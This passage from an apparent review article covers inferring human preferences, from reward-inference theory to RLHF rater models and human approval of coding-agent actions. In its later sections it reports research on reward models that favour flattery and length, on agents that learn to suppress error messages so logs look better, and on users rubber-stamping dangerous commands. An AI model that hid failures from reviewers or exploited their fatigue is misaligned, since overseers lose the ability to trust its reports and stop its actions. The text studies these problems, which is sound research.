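To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function. It does little to narrow down the planner either, since any planner that would produce π from some reward function remains possible.

Suppose a man buys a doughnut every morning on his way to work. Three of the pairs that explain this are:

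| Explanation | Reward for buying | Reward for walking past | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| He likes doughnuts and is rational | 1 | 0 | takes the action with the highest reward |
| He hates doughnuts and is perverse | −1 | 0 | takes the action with the lowest reward |
| He wants nothing | 0 | 0 | buys a doughnut whatever the rewards are |

The same construction works for any behaviour. If we give 1 point to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, a rational planner will reproduce the behaviour. A planner that minimises reward will also reproduce it if we reverse the signs of the rewards. The third explanation resembles a habit but is more extreme, because no change in what the person wants could affect what they do.

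Experiments don't help to choose between the three explanations, because each test only adds a fact about π that all three can fit. Suppose a researcher gives the man a large breakfast, and he then walks past the shop without buying a doughnut. On the first explanation, a doughnut is worth less to him when he is full. On the second, he hates doughnuts less when he is full, so his perverse planner avoids them. On the third, his rule was always "buy a doughnut unless full".

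Some ambiguity about reward functions is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the man's ranking of the options unchanged, so an assistant that confuses the two versions does no harm. But the three explanations in the table call for different actions. An assistant should bring him doughnuts on the first and keep them away from him on the second, and on the third it makes no difference. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function consistent with the observed behaviour would make it lose at least half of the maximum possible loss. Suppose the man values having a doughnut at either 1 or −1, and going without one at the opposite value. An assistant that always brings one loses 2 points if he hates them. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 point either way, and no other rule guarantees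 a smaller expected loss.

The ambiguity also affects how we describe manipulation. Suppose an advertising system gets the man to buy three doughnuts a day. Perhaps he now wants three and is buying them rationally, or perhaps he still wants one and the system has interfered with his planner. The system overrode his preferences only in the second account, but both accounts fit everything he did before and after the campaign.

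### Why simplicity does not help

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this preference doesn't rule out a perverse man who hates doughnuts, even though he seems more contrived than a man who likes them. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing.

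First, any pair that explains π already contains π, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. A program needs only a few extra bits, a, to do this:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

Second, a program that has π can easily build one of the degenerate pairs, such as "ignore the rewards and do π". This also takes only a few extra bits, b:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b

Together, these give K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b. If the simplest sensible account of the man takes a million bits, and a and b are 500 bits each, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,001,000 bits and perhaps far fewer. A separate argument covers reversed values. Putting a minus sign in front of both the sensible planner and the reward function gives a new pair that is almost exactly as simple and predicts the same behaviour, but the man wants the opposite under the new pair.

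The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. Complexity depends on the language, and one could design a language in which the sensible pair is just "0" and every other pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require that steps such as running a planner or reversing a sign have short programs. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, but ordinary languages easily meet this requirement. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help either, because a planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy.

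They also conjecture, without proving it, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible account has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an arbitrary number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about both across and within cultures. If the conjecture is right, preferring simple explanations would favour the wrong ones. Even without it, the proved result shows that simplicity can't reliably pick out the right one.

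Both results are consistent with people having wants that others can discover. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational.

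### Assuming that people are roughly rational

The usual assumption is that people mostly do what is good for them by their own standards. This rules out the perverse planner and the planner that ignores rewards, but it leaves open how to interpret ordinary mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. She probably underestimated the work. But an observer who assumes only random error can't tell whether she underestimated the work or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes that she gives too much weight to immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that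 she could enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn such biases from data instead of assuming them. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving around small grids where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were rational, while others were short-sighted, were drawn to nearby rewards, or underestimated or overestimated the chance of slipping off course. Half chose with softmax noise. The researchers then used a neural network to infer both how these people planned and what they wanted. They knew the true rewards, so they could measure how much reward a perfect planner would collect if it acted on the inferred ones.

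| Method | Share of possible reward, average of all twelve | Actions predicted on new grids, rational person |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a rational planner | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume a softmax planner | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

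The last row shows the theorem in practice. Without any assumption about rationality, the program predicted actions better than any other method in the table, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. A designer who picked the method that best predicts behaviour would therefore pick the worst one for finding out what people want.

Learning people's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network planned imprecisely. When the person was rational, an exact calculation that assumed rationality recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, while the network that had learned from known rewards recovered 86.9%. The exact calculation also did better for all five biased people who chose without noise. But for some people whose choices were noisy, it recovered less than 9%. A simple assumption can therefore work better than a flexible method even when it is slightly wrong,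 but it can also fail badly, and the observer may not know which kind of person she is watching.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, removed much of the clumsiness by leaving out the planner. They trained a network on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, so that it learned to infer rewards directly from behaviour. It came close to the best possible score on the benchmark of Shah and colleagues, and it also worked on simulated robot tasks, even when the behaviour was very poor. The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt at the task, so the network could also learn from someone pointing at what she wants.

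The true rewards are hard to obtain. Experimenters can pay people for reaching a target and assume that they want the money, but in the laboratory tests of habit, researchers could not even be sure that people had stopped wanting a snack. The method also works only if people behave the same way in training and in use. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people's biases probably differ between tasks, so a network trained on paid games might be wrong about how someone chooses breakfast.

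### Modelling particular limits

Another option is to put particular human limits into the planner. Suppose the man with the doughnuts discounts the future hyperbolically, meaning that the value of a benefit falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that:

value now = benefit ÷ (1 + delay in days)

Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to a man when he eats it, and skipping it is worth 10 a day later, when he feels healthier. He discounts hyperbolically, dividing each value by one plus the delay in days. At the shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and skipping it is worth 10/2 = 5, so he buys it. A day earlier, the doughnut was worth 6/2 = 3 and skipping it was worth 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so he planned to skip it. If he knows about this weakness, he may take a longer route to work to avoid the shop. An observer who assumes he is a softmax planner might conclude that he enjoys the walk. One who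 allows for hyperbolic discounting can infer that he would rather not eat doughnuts, and that he bought them only because he was passing the shop.

A biased person's choices can even reveal more about their preferences than a rational person's would, but only if the observer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever reward she prefers, so her path reveals nothing about her preferences. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers.

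Recent work extends this approach to other limits. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates biases by modelling people's limited attention as they plan, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) estimates both what an agent wants and how hard it is for the agent to gather information. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods assume a fixed policy, although people often learn while they act. An observer shouldn't conclude that a newcomer who buys each kind of pastry once likes them all equally, because she is still finding out what she likes.

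The observer also has to know which options a person could consider. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys the product with the flashy packaging because she has no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that overlooks this will conclude that she values the packaging. In the most extreme case, a robot that is wrong about a person's options mistakes the best feedback they could give for the worst and infers the opposite of what they want.

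Each of these models can explain some mistakes that softmax cannot, but the observer still has to decide which limits to include. The same doughnut purchases fit both a man giving in to temptation and a man who simply likes doughnuts. The detour favours the first explanation only if we assume people take detours for sensible reasons.

### Asking people what they want

An observer could also ask the man whether he likes doughnuts. Formally, this changes nothing, because his answer is also behaviour and so part of π. A perverse man who hates doughnuts and wants to tell the truth would say that he loves them. But if the observer assumes that people usually try to tell the truth about their likes, the man's answer rules out the perverse explanation. He can also say what he would do in situations nobody has observed, such as if he were trying to lose weight.

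What people say about themselves still needs interpreting. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with question order, and that people don't see all of their own biases. They also cite an experiment in which participants changed their minds about which choices were rational after hearing arguments for one side. Reflection may improve a person's judgement, but the result can depend on which arguments she hears first. An assistant that treats reflection as evidence therefore needs an assumption about which kinds of reflection to trust.

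Examining someone's brain might provide evidence that behaviour can't. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker and must decide whether to call Bob's bet or fold. She holds strong cards, but Bob is playing very confidently. If she wants money and judges by her cards, she calls because she expects to win. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and judges by his confidence, she calls because she expects to lose. A researcher who could follow her reasoning in her brain might tell which goal she had, but would need to know which brain activity represented the cards and which represented winning, and establishing that would require further assumptions.

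### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

In tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel, for any model and any set of observations there could be a person whose behaviour is extremely close to the model but whose true rewards are very far from the inferred ones. The researchers construct such a person by changing her behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happened to record. They consider this unlikely in practice, since real biases don't depend on what someone recorded.

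The encouraging result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it says that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. It then follows that:

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error of the model

The model's error is a standard measure of how far its probabilities for each action differ from the person's, and c is larger when her choices determine the rewards more precisely. Halving the model's error halves the largest possible reward error. The condition can fail even in simple navigation problems, but in all the researchers' simulations, the inferred rewards became more accurate as the model improved.

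The researchers also tested ten volunteers on a computer game in which the player had to land a spacecraft on a pad. Many crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the volunteers, then moved their assumed model of the player step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The closer the model came, the better they could infer what the players were aiming for. But the only unknown was a single number, the position of the landing pad, whereas human values have many more dimensions in which an inference can go wrong.

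Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion than Hong and colleagues, whom they criticise for comparing reward functions number by number. If a doughnut is worth 0.01 under one reward function and −0.01 under another, the numbers are close but they imply opposite choices. Skalse and Abate's own measure scores, from 0 to 1, how differently two reward functions rank all possible policies. They prove that, under the most common models of behaviour, even a tiny error about how much a person discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, can produce a distance of at least 0.5, where the inferred rewards have almost nothing to do with the true ones.

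This is because some rewards cancel out over time and so don't affect behaviour. Suppose the man values a reward tomorrow at 0.90 of the same reward today, while the observer assumes 0.91. The observer might attribute to him a reward of 910 for entering the shop and a penalty of 1,000 the next day. At a discount factor of 0.91, these cancel exactly, so they don't change the behaviour the observer's model predicts, and the data provide no evidence against them. At his true discount factor, they add up to 910 − 900 = 10. If a doughnut is worth 1 to him, an assistant that relied on the inferred rewards would give far more weight to getting him into the shop than to what he ate.

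This is a worst case, and an observer who considers only modest rewards for a few features, such as taste and price, would not come up with it. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions may avoid some of their results if the true reward function satisfies them. Some errors are also harmless by their measure. For example, assuming the wrong β in the softmax rule only scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor. That holds when β is the same everywhere, but in the matrix games of Zhu and colleagues, people chose less consistently in more complex games.

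The two groups disagree partly because Hong and colleagues ask what usually happens, while Skalse and Abate ask what an observer can guarantee. A better model of a person will probably improve the inferred rewards on the whole, but those rewards can still be wrong even when the model predicts her behaviour accurately. Skalse and Abate's longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), concludes that nobody can realistically remove all the ambiguity and error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It adds that this matters less to someone who only wants to imitate a person, because wrongly inferred preferences can still help a program copy what she does.

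### Whether there is a true reward function to find

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, denies that people have a true reward function to find, as the work discussed so far has assumed. His example is a thermostat that turns on the heating when its sensor is too cold. We might say that it wants the house to be warm. But if someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat does nothing about it, and now it seems to want only the ground floor to be warm. Steiner thinks it is a mistake to ask which of these it really wants. In his view, "wanting" is part of how we describe the thermostat, and each description works only in some surroundings. To predict the thermostat in more surroundings, we have to describe its wiring in more detail, until saying what it wants adds nothing.

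Steiner thinks that what a person seems to want depends on his surroundings. Where humans evolved, he behaves as if he wants fresh fruit. Put crisps in front of him and he behaves as if he wants whatever tastes good, and after an injection of heroin he behaves as if he wants more heroin. Predicting his response to the crisps requires a description of his tastes, and predicting his response to the heroin requires one of his brain chemistry. Steiner doesn't think any one level of description reveals the person's true values. An AI system therefore can't simply assume that people are agents and infer their values. It would have to learn how people describe one another's wants and use those descriptions to guide its plans. Steiner expects the descriptions to fail in surroundings very different from those where people developed them, so a system that followed his view would have reason to be cautious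 about creating such surroundings.

Steiner agrees that people want things in the everyday sense, and denies only that the physical facts about a person determine one correct list of wants. He can therefore accept the objection that anyone who builds an AI system to get something already treats herself as wanting it, and could hardly say what would make the system bad without mentioning wants. A designer can still act on the wants she recognises in herself. But if she describes them in two ways that conflict in a new situation, Steiner's view implies that she will have to choose between them, because no hidden fact settles which is right.

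John Wentworth and David Lorell note that people talk as if they can be wrong about their own values. Someone may say that she was disappointed when she got what she thought she wanted, or that she spent years pursuing what other people expected of her. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the brain likewise holds beliefs about its values and uses feelings of pleasure and disgust as evidence about them.

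In their example, someone tries escamoles for the first time, enjoys them, and concludes they are good. He then learns they are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and thinks less of them. When someone tells him they are healthy, his opinion rises again, although he feels no new pleasure. Later he reflects that any insect would disgust him, whatever his values. The disgust is then weaker evidence against escamoles, just as a wet pavement is weaker evidence of rain once we learn the sprinkler was on.

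Wentworth and Lorell leave open whether these beliefs refer to anything real. They compare values to a computer-generated apple on a television screen. We can learn about the apple and predict what it will look like next, although there is no apple behind the screen. Critics reply that no fact then determines which signals are errors. If a woman who loves singing finds it pointless while she is ill, the illness may be hiding her love of singing, or she may value singing only when she is well. Wentworth and Lorell accept that some such uncertainty may remain even with all the evidence, but argue that the idea of a value can still be useful for prediction. Others object that people often think they are discovering their values when their values are changing. This is also a natural reading of the panel studies of young adults.

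If this account is right, an AI system should not maximise a person's pleasure, because pleasure is only evidence of what she values. Causing a feeling directly, with a drug for instance, would tamper with that evidence. The system also should not treat her current opinion of her values as final, but should help her find out what she values and let her revise her conclusions.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a more practical position. Taking what he called the intentional stance means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In one of his examples, a woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and asks him to buy wine on the way. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. Martians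 who could calculate the movement of every particle could also predict this, but with immensely more work. If they never thought in terms of beliefs and desires, Dennett argued, they would miss a pattern that is really there. In his view, having beliefs and desires simply means behaving in a way that this stance reliably predicts. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) develops a mathematical version of the idea and studies when an environment singles out one policy from all the possible ones.

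Part of the case for Dennett's stance is that a few beliefs and desires can replace a long list of what someone does in each situation. The degenerate explanation in which the planner ignores rewards doesn't compress behaviour this way, because it merely restates the list. But the sensible explanation with both signs reversed compresses behaviour just as well. Dennett's stance excludes it because the observer assumes rationality from the start, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs. The stance also gives no guidance on which of a person's desires to serve. An observer might use it to predict perfectly that a man will eat a third doughnut if someone offers it, but that doesn't imply that anyone should offer it.

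An AI system that followed Dennett would describe a person as an agent wherever doing so predicts more than a simpler rule does for the same effort. Suppose a man buys a doughnut whenever he passes a certain shop on his way to work, and the shop closes for a week. If he walks to another shop, and on Friday asks a colleague to bring him a doughnut, a desire for doughnuts explains both new actions, and an AI assistant has reason to help him find one. If he walks straight to his desk and never mentions doughnuts, the rule "buys a doughnut when he passes the shop" predicts his behaviour just as well, and the assistant has no good reason to order him one.

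## Modelling the people who judge and approve AI output

Developers of chatbots and AI agents infer what people want mostly from clicks, such as when a rater picks the better of two answers or a user lets an agent run a command. To treat a click as evidence of what someone wants, a developer needs a model of the person clicking. The usual model is much simpler than real people are.

### How comparisons become a reward

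In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually turn raters' comparisons into a reward function with the softmax rule for two options. Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (V(A) − V(B))))

If β is 1 and answer A is worth 1.5 while answer B is worth 0.3, the difference is 1.2 and a rater should pick A about 77% of the time. The developer works backwards from the percentages to the values. If raters also prefer B to a third answer, C, 69% of the time, then B is worth 0.8 more than C. A is then worth 2.0 more than C, and the model predicts that raters would prefer A to C 88% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

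The model assumes that all raters share one scale of value, that their errors are random and independent, and that they can see everything they are judging. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) recounts a proof that, under these assumptions, unlimited comparisons reveal the value raters place on every course of events, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. Nobody can infer people's goals from their behaviour without assuming something about how they choose actions to pursue those goals, and the model supplies that assumption.

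### How raters depart from the model

Raters often disagree. When Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, two raters of the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time. That would happen if 84% of raters favoured the same answer in every pair (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), or if everyone agreed on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. In the first case, the disagreement could be noise, and asking more raters would remove it. In the second, half the raters may want something different from the other half, and no single reward function can represent both.

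Errors that raters share are worse than errors they make independently. If each of five raters independently picks the worse answer 30% of the time, the majority is wrong only 16% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, however many raters there are.

Length, confidence and flattery all seem to cause errors that raters share. In 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, found that longer answers won more votes and that length affected votes far more than headings, lists or bold type. Longer answers can be better, but Prasann Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement in rated quality that training on human feedback had brought. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo (2023) had a model write answers in more and less assertive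 styles, and found that raters overlooked more factual errors in the more assertive ones.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people rated flattering answers as higher in quality and placed more trust in the models that gave them. That year, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this had weakened another reward that limited flattery.

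Raters are probably less reliable on harder material too. People's choices were noisier in the more complex matrix games, and code seems to pose a similar problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, which are AI systems that write code and run commands. They found that 55% had difficulty reviewing large changes and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code. Suppose raters prefer a correct solution to a wrong one 90% of the time on easy problems but 60% of the time on hard ones. If the people training a system set β to 1 for both, they will infer that a correct solution is worth 2.2 more than a wrong one on easy problems but only 0.4 more on hard ones. The system will then be rewarded less for being correct on the hard problems, where raters most need its help.

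Training a model on human feedback can make the raters' task even harder. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. The training did not make the model better at either task, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

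A model's wording may also affect people with relevant training. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave questions from the US medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered, read an AI analysis and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in 2.8% of cases they changed a right answer to a wrong one. One participant correctly ignored a patient's earwax because the patient could hear well, but changed the answer when the analysis mentioned undiagnosed hearing loss.

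Zirui Cheng and colleagues attribute many of the participants' changes of answer to biases, most often deference to the AI as an authority. But deference was often sensible, because the models were right in 65% of cases and the participants in fewer than half. The participants also explained their changes after learning the correct answers, which may have influenced their explanations. The most direct sign of harm is that people who started with the right answer abandoned it in 10.3% of cases when the model was wrong, compared with 5.6% when it was right.

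### When the rater sees only part of the work

Even a careful rater with no bias can reward the wrong behaviour if she sees only part of what a system did. Lang and colleagues show this with an agent that installs two programs while the rater reads only the log. Installing the first is worth 1 point to the rater. Installing the second is worth 10 points if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure is worth −6 points instead of −5, because the rater would rather know about it.

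Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time. If the log mentions only the first program, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried to install the second. She therefore values this log at 0.5 × (1 − 6) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. She values a log that reports the failure at 1 − 5 = −4, so she prefers the log that leaves out the second program.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
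|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first program | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the second and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

An agent trained on the evaluator's choices will hide its errors unless she thinks that more than five in six of the logs that show no error come from failures.

Suspicion can cause a different problem. If the second installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the first program. But stopping leaves a silent log, and a rater who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values that log at −4.4. The agent can raise its score to −2.5 by attempting the second installation, even though the attempt will usually fail openly. The rater's impression is then accurate, but she loses 3.5 points of true value.

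Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They assume that the same events always produce the same observations, and prove that an agent whose behaviour looks best to the rater but is not truly best must show at least one of these faults. Compared with a truly best agent, it either leads her to overestimate its work more, or gives up real value so that she underestimates its work less. Neither fault requires any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever looked good to the rater.

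### Modelling what the rater believes

A developer who knew what a rater believed could interpret her judgement as being about the events she thought she was seeing. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, take an example from an early experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because in the video it seemed to be holding the ball. If a developer knows about this mistake, the approval is still good evidence that those raters want the hand to grasp the ball.

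Lang and Forré represent a rater's belief about an output as a list of features with strengths, such as how simple a piece of code is or whether it has a security hole. Her rating is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much she values that feature. If she values working code at 4 and a security hole at −10, but overlooks the hole in a working program, she rates the program at 4. If she never notices a hole in any program, her ratings are consistent with any value for security holes, even a positive one, and a system trained on them might learn to add more holes.

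A developer can correct the inference if the rater notices a hole in just one other program. She rates that program at 4 − 10 = −6, which shows how much she dislikes holes. If the developer knows that she missed the first hole, they can then correct the first program's value to −6 too. In general, raters do not have to understand everything a system does, but they must recognise each kind of problem that matters at least some of the time.

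It is hard to know what the rater believes. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable language model's internal representations as the list of features. A second version of the model, perhaps instructed to read like a typical human evaluator, would represent the rater's understanding. Another option is an earlier version from partway through training, which might have blind spots similar to the rater's. Lang and Forré describe this part of the proposal as speculative. The evidence on simulated survey respondents is also a reason for caution, because they were better informed and more logical than real people. A simulated rater with the same fault would notice flaws that the real rater missed.

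Even exact information about a rater's beliefs may not be enough to work out what she values. Lang and colleagues tested four versions of their installation problems, giving the program the exact beliefs of a simulated rater. Accounting for those beliefs led to the best behaviour in three versions, where the standard method had failed. In the other version, whose numbers are in the table, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices could not show how much she valued success with suppression and success without it separately.

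### An assistant that knows it may be wrong

A different approach is to build an assistant that treats its model of the person as uncertain and asks before acting. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when an assistant would choose to ask. In their off-switch game, the assistant can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let the person allow or stop it.

Suppose an AI assistant is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking her is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If she can always tell whether the action is good, asking her first is worth 6, because she stops every bad action. If she makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, asking is worth 4.8 − 0.8 = 4, which is still better than acting without asking. But if the assistant is certain that the action is worth 10, acting is worth 10 and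 asking only 8, since she may stop it by mistake.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study an assistant that learns from a person's choices. They prove that if the person is perfectly rational, the assistant always has reason to remain under her supervision. If she is boundedly rational, the assistant remains under her supervision only when it represents its uncertainty about what she wants. A reward model that gives each answer a single score, with no measure of uncertainty, does not meet this condition.

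Benavoli and colleagues also show that the usual way of collecting comparisons can make people look less rational than they are. A rater who cannot rank two answers must still pick one, and may pick the other next time. An assistant will interpret the change as an error and, if it is confident enough, will have less reason to consult the rater. An option to say "I can't compare these" would avoid the problem, although raters might also choose it to save effort.

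The argument for asking depends on people considering the question. In the example, asking was worth twice as much as acting because the user answered correctly 80% of the time.

### Approval as a habit

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka and colleagues showed in 1999 that this bias can make people miss events they would otherwise notice. Students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that usually warned them of important events. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students without one.

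Experience reduces the bias towards accepting AI suggestions but does not remove it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than a radiologist's software does. Before running a command or changing a file, an agent may wait for the user to click "allow". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped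 reading them.

A better test is to include a request that people ought to refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for an automated check to replace these requests. The testers also had less at stake than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. Those who got through more requests may have been the fastest clickers, which would exaggerate the decline.

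Surveys suggest that the problem extends beyond paid testers. Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners about permission requests. A third said they had become less careful over time, and about a fifth said they approved by default. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some kinds of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions this way more often than those who did not. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how many requests they approve.

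Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but users can only interrupt mistakes they notice.

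### What a routine approval reveals

Clicking "allow" without reading looks like a habit cued by the request, but it could also be a sensible way to save effort. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each takes ten seconds, a user who spots 17% of dangerous commands must read for about 16 hours, on average, to stop one. A researcher could test the two explanations by warning users that the session contains a dangerous command. Users who were saving effort should start reading, while those acting from habit might keep clicking "allow" for a while.

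In either case, approval is weak evidence that a particular command is safe. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and users approve 97% of the safe ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did. An approval then lowers the chance that a command is dangerous from 1% to 0.89%. A refusal is more informative, raising the chance to 4.4%. If users refuse 5% of dangerous commands, as in long sessions, an approval lowers the chance only to 0.98%.

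The assistant in the off-switch game would gain little from asking such a user. If she approved 97% of the good actions and 86.4% of the bad ones, asking would be worth about 2.4, compared with 2 for acting without asking.

The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so a developer who applied the Bradley-Terry formula to their clicks would absurdly conclude that they valued running such a command 1.85 log-odds units more than refusing it. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. Designers should be especially careful with tools that learn from past decisions when to stop asking, because these tools could stop asking users who approved commands only because they were tired.

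### Fewer questions and better checks

One response is to ask users for approval less often and about larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. An answer that is yes 97% of the time can carry at most 0.19 bits of information, and one that is yes 61% of the time at most 0.96 bits, so one decision about a plan can reveal as much as five about individual requests. Users may reject plans more often simply because plans are more often wrong, but a plan also gives them more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares approval designs, counts plans among the most informative things agents show users and single-line raw commands among the least.

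*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires to support asking less often. In the model, sending her every action can be less safe than sending only some, because the extra requests use up attention that the risky ones need. This result comes from a model, not an experiment with people. Anthropic's figures also suggest a limit to how much rest can help, since testers early in a session still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

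Sending users fewer approval requests will therefore help most if each one is easier to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request gave too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve four kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Careful people may do both, so it would take an experiment to show whether displaying the changes makes anyone more careful.

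In a study that Salerno and colleagues describe, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who wrote their own rules in advance blocked fewer of the actions that went too far than those who approved each action or relied on an automated reviewer. Setting rules in advance could spare people from making decisions when tired, but these participants chose "ask me" for most of their rules, so they still had to decide while they were busy.

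An automated check can handle the routine requests. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. That figure leaves out safe commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. If people see only the requests that the check flags as doubtful, "allow" is no longer nearly always the right answer, and they have more reason to read each request.

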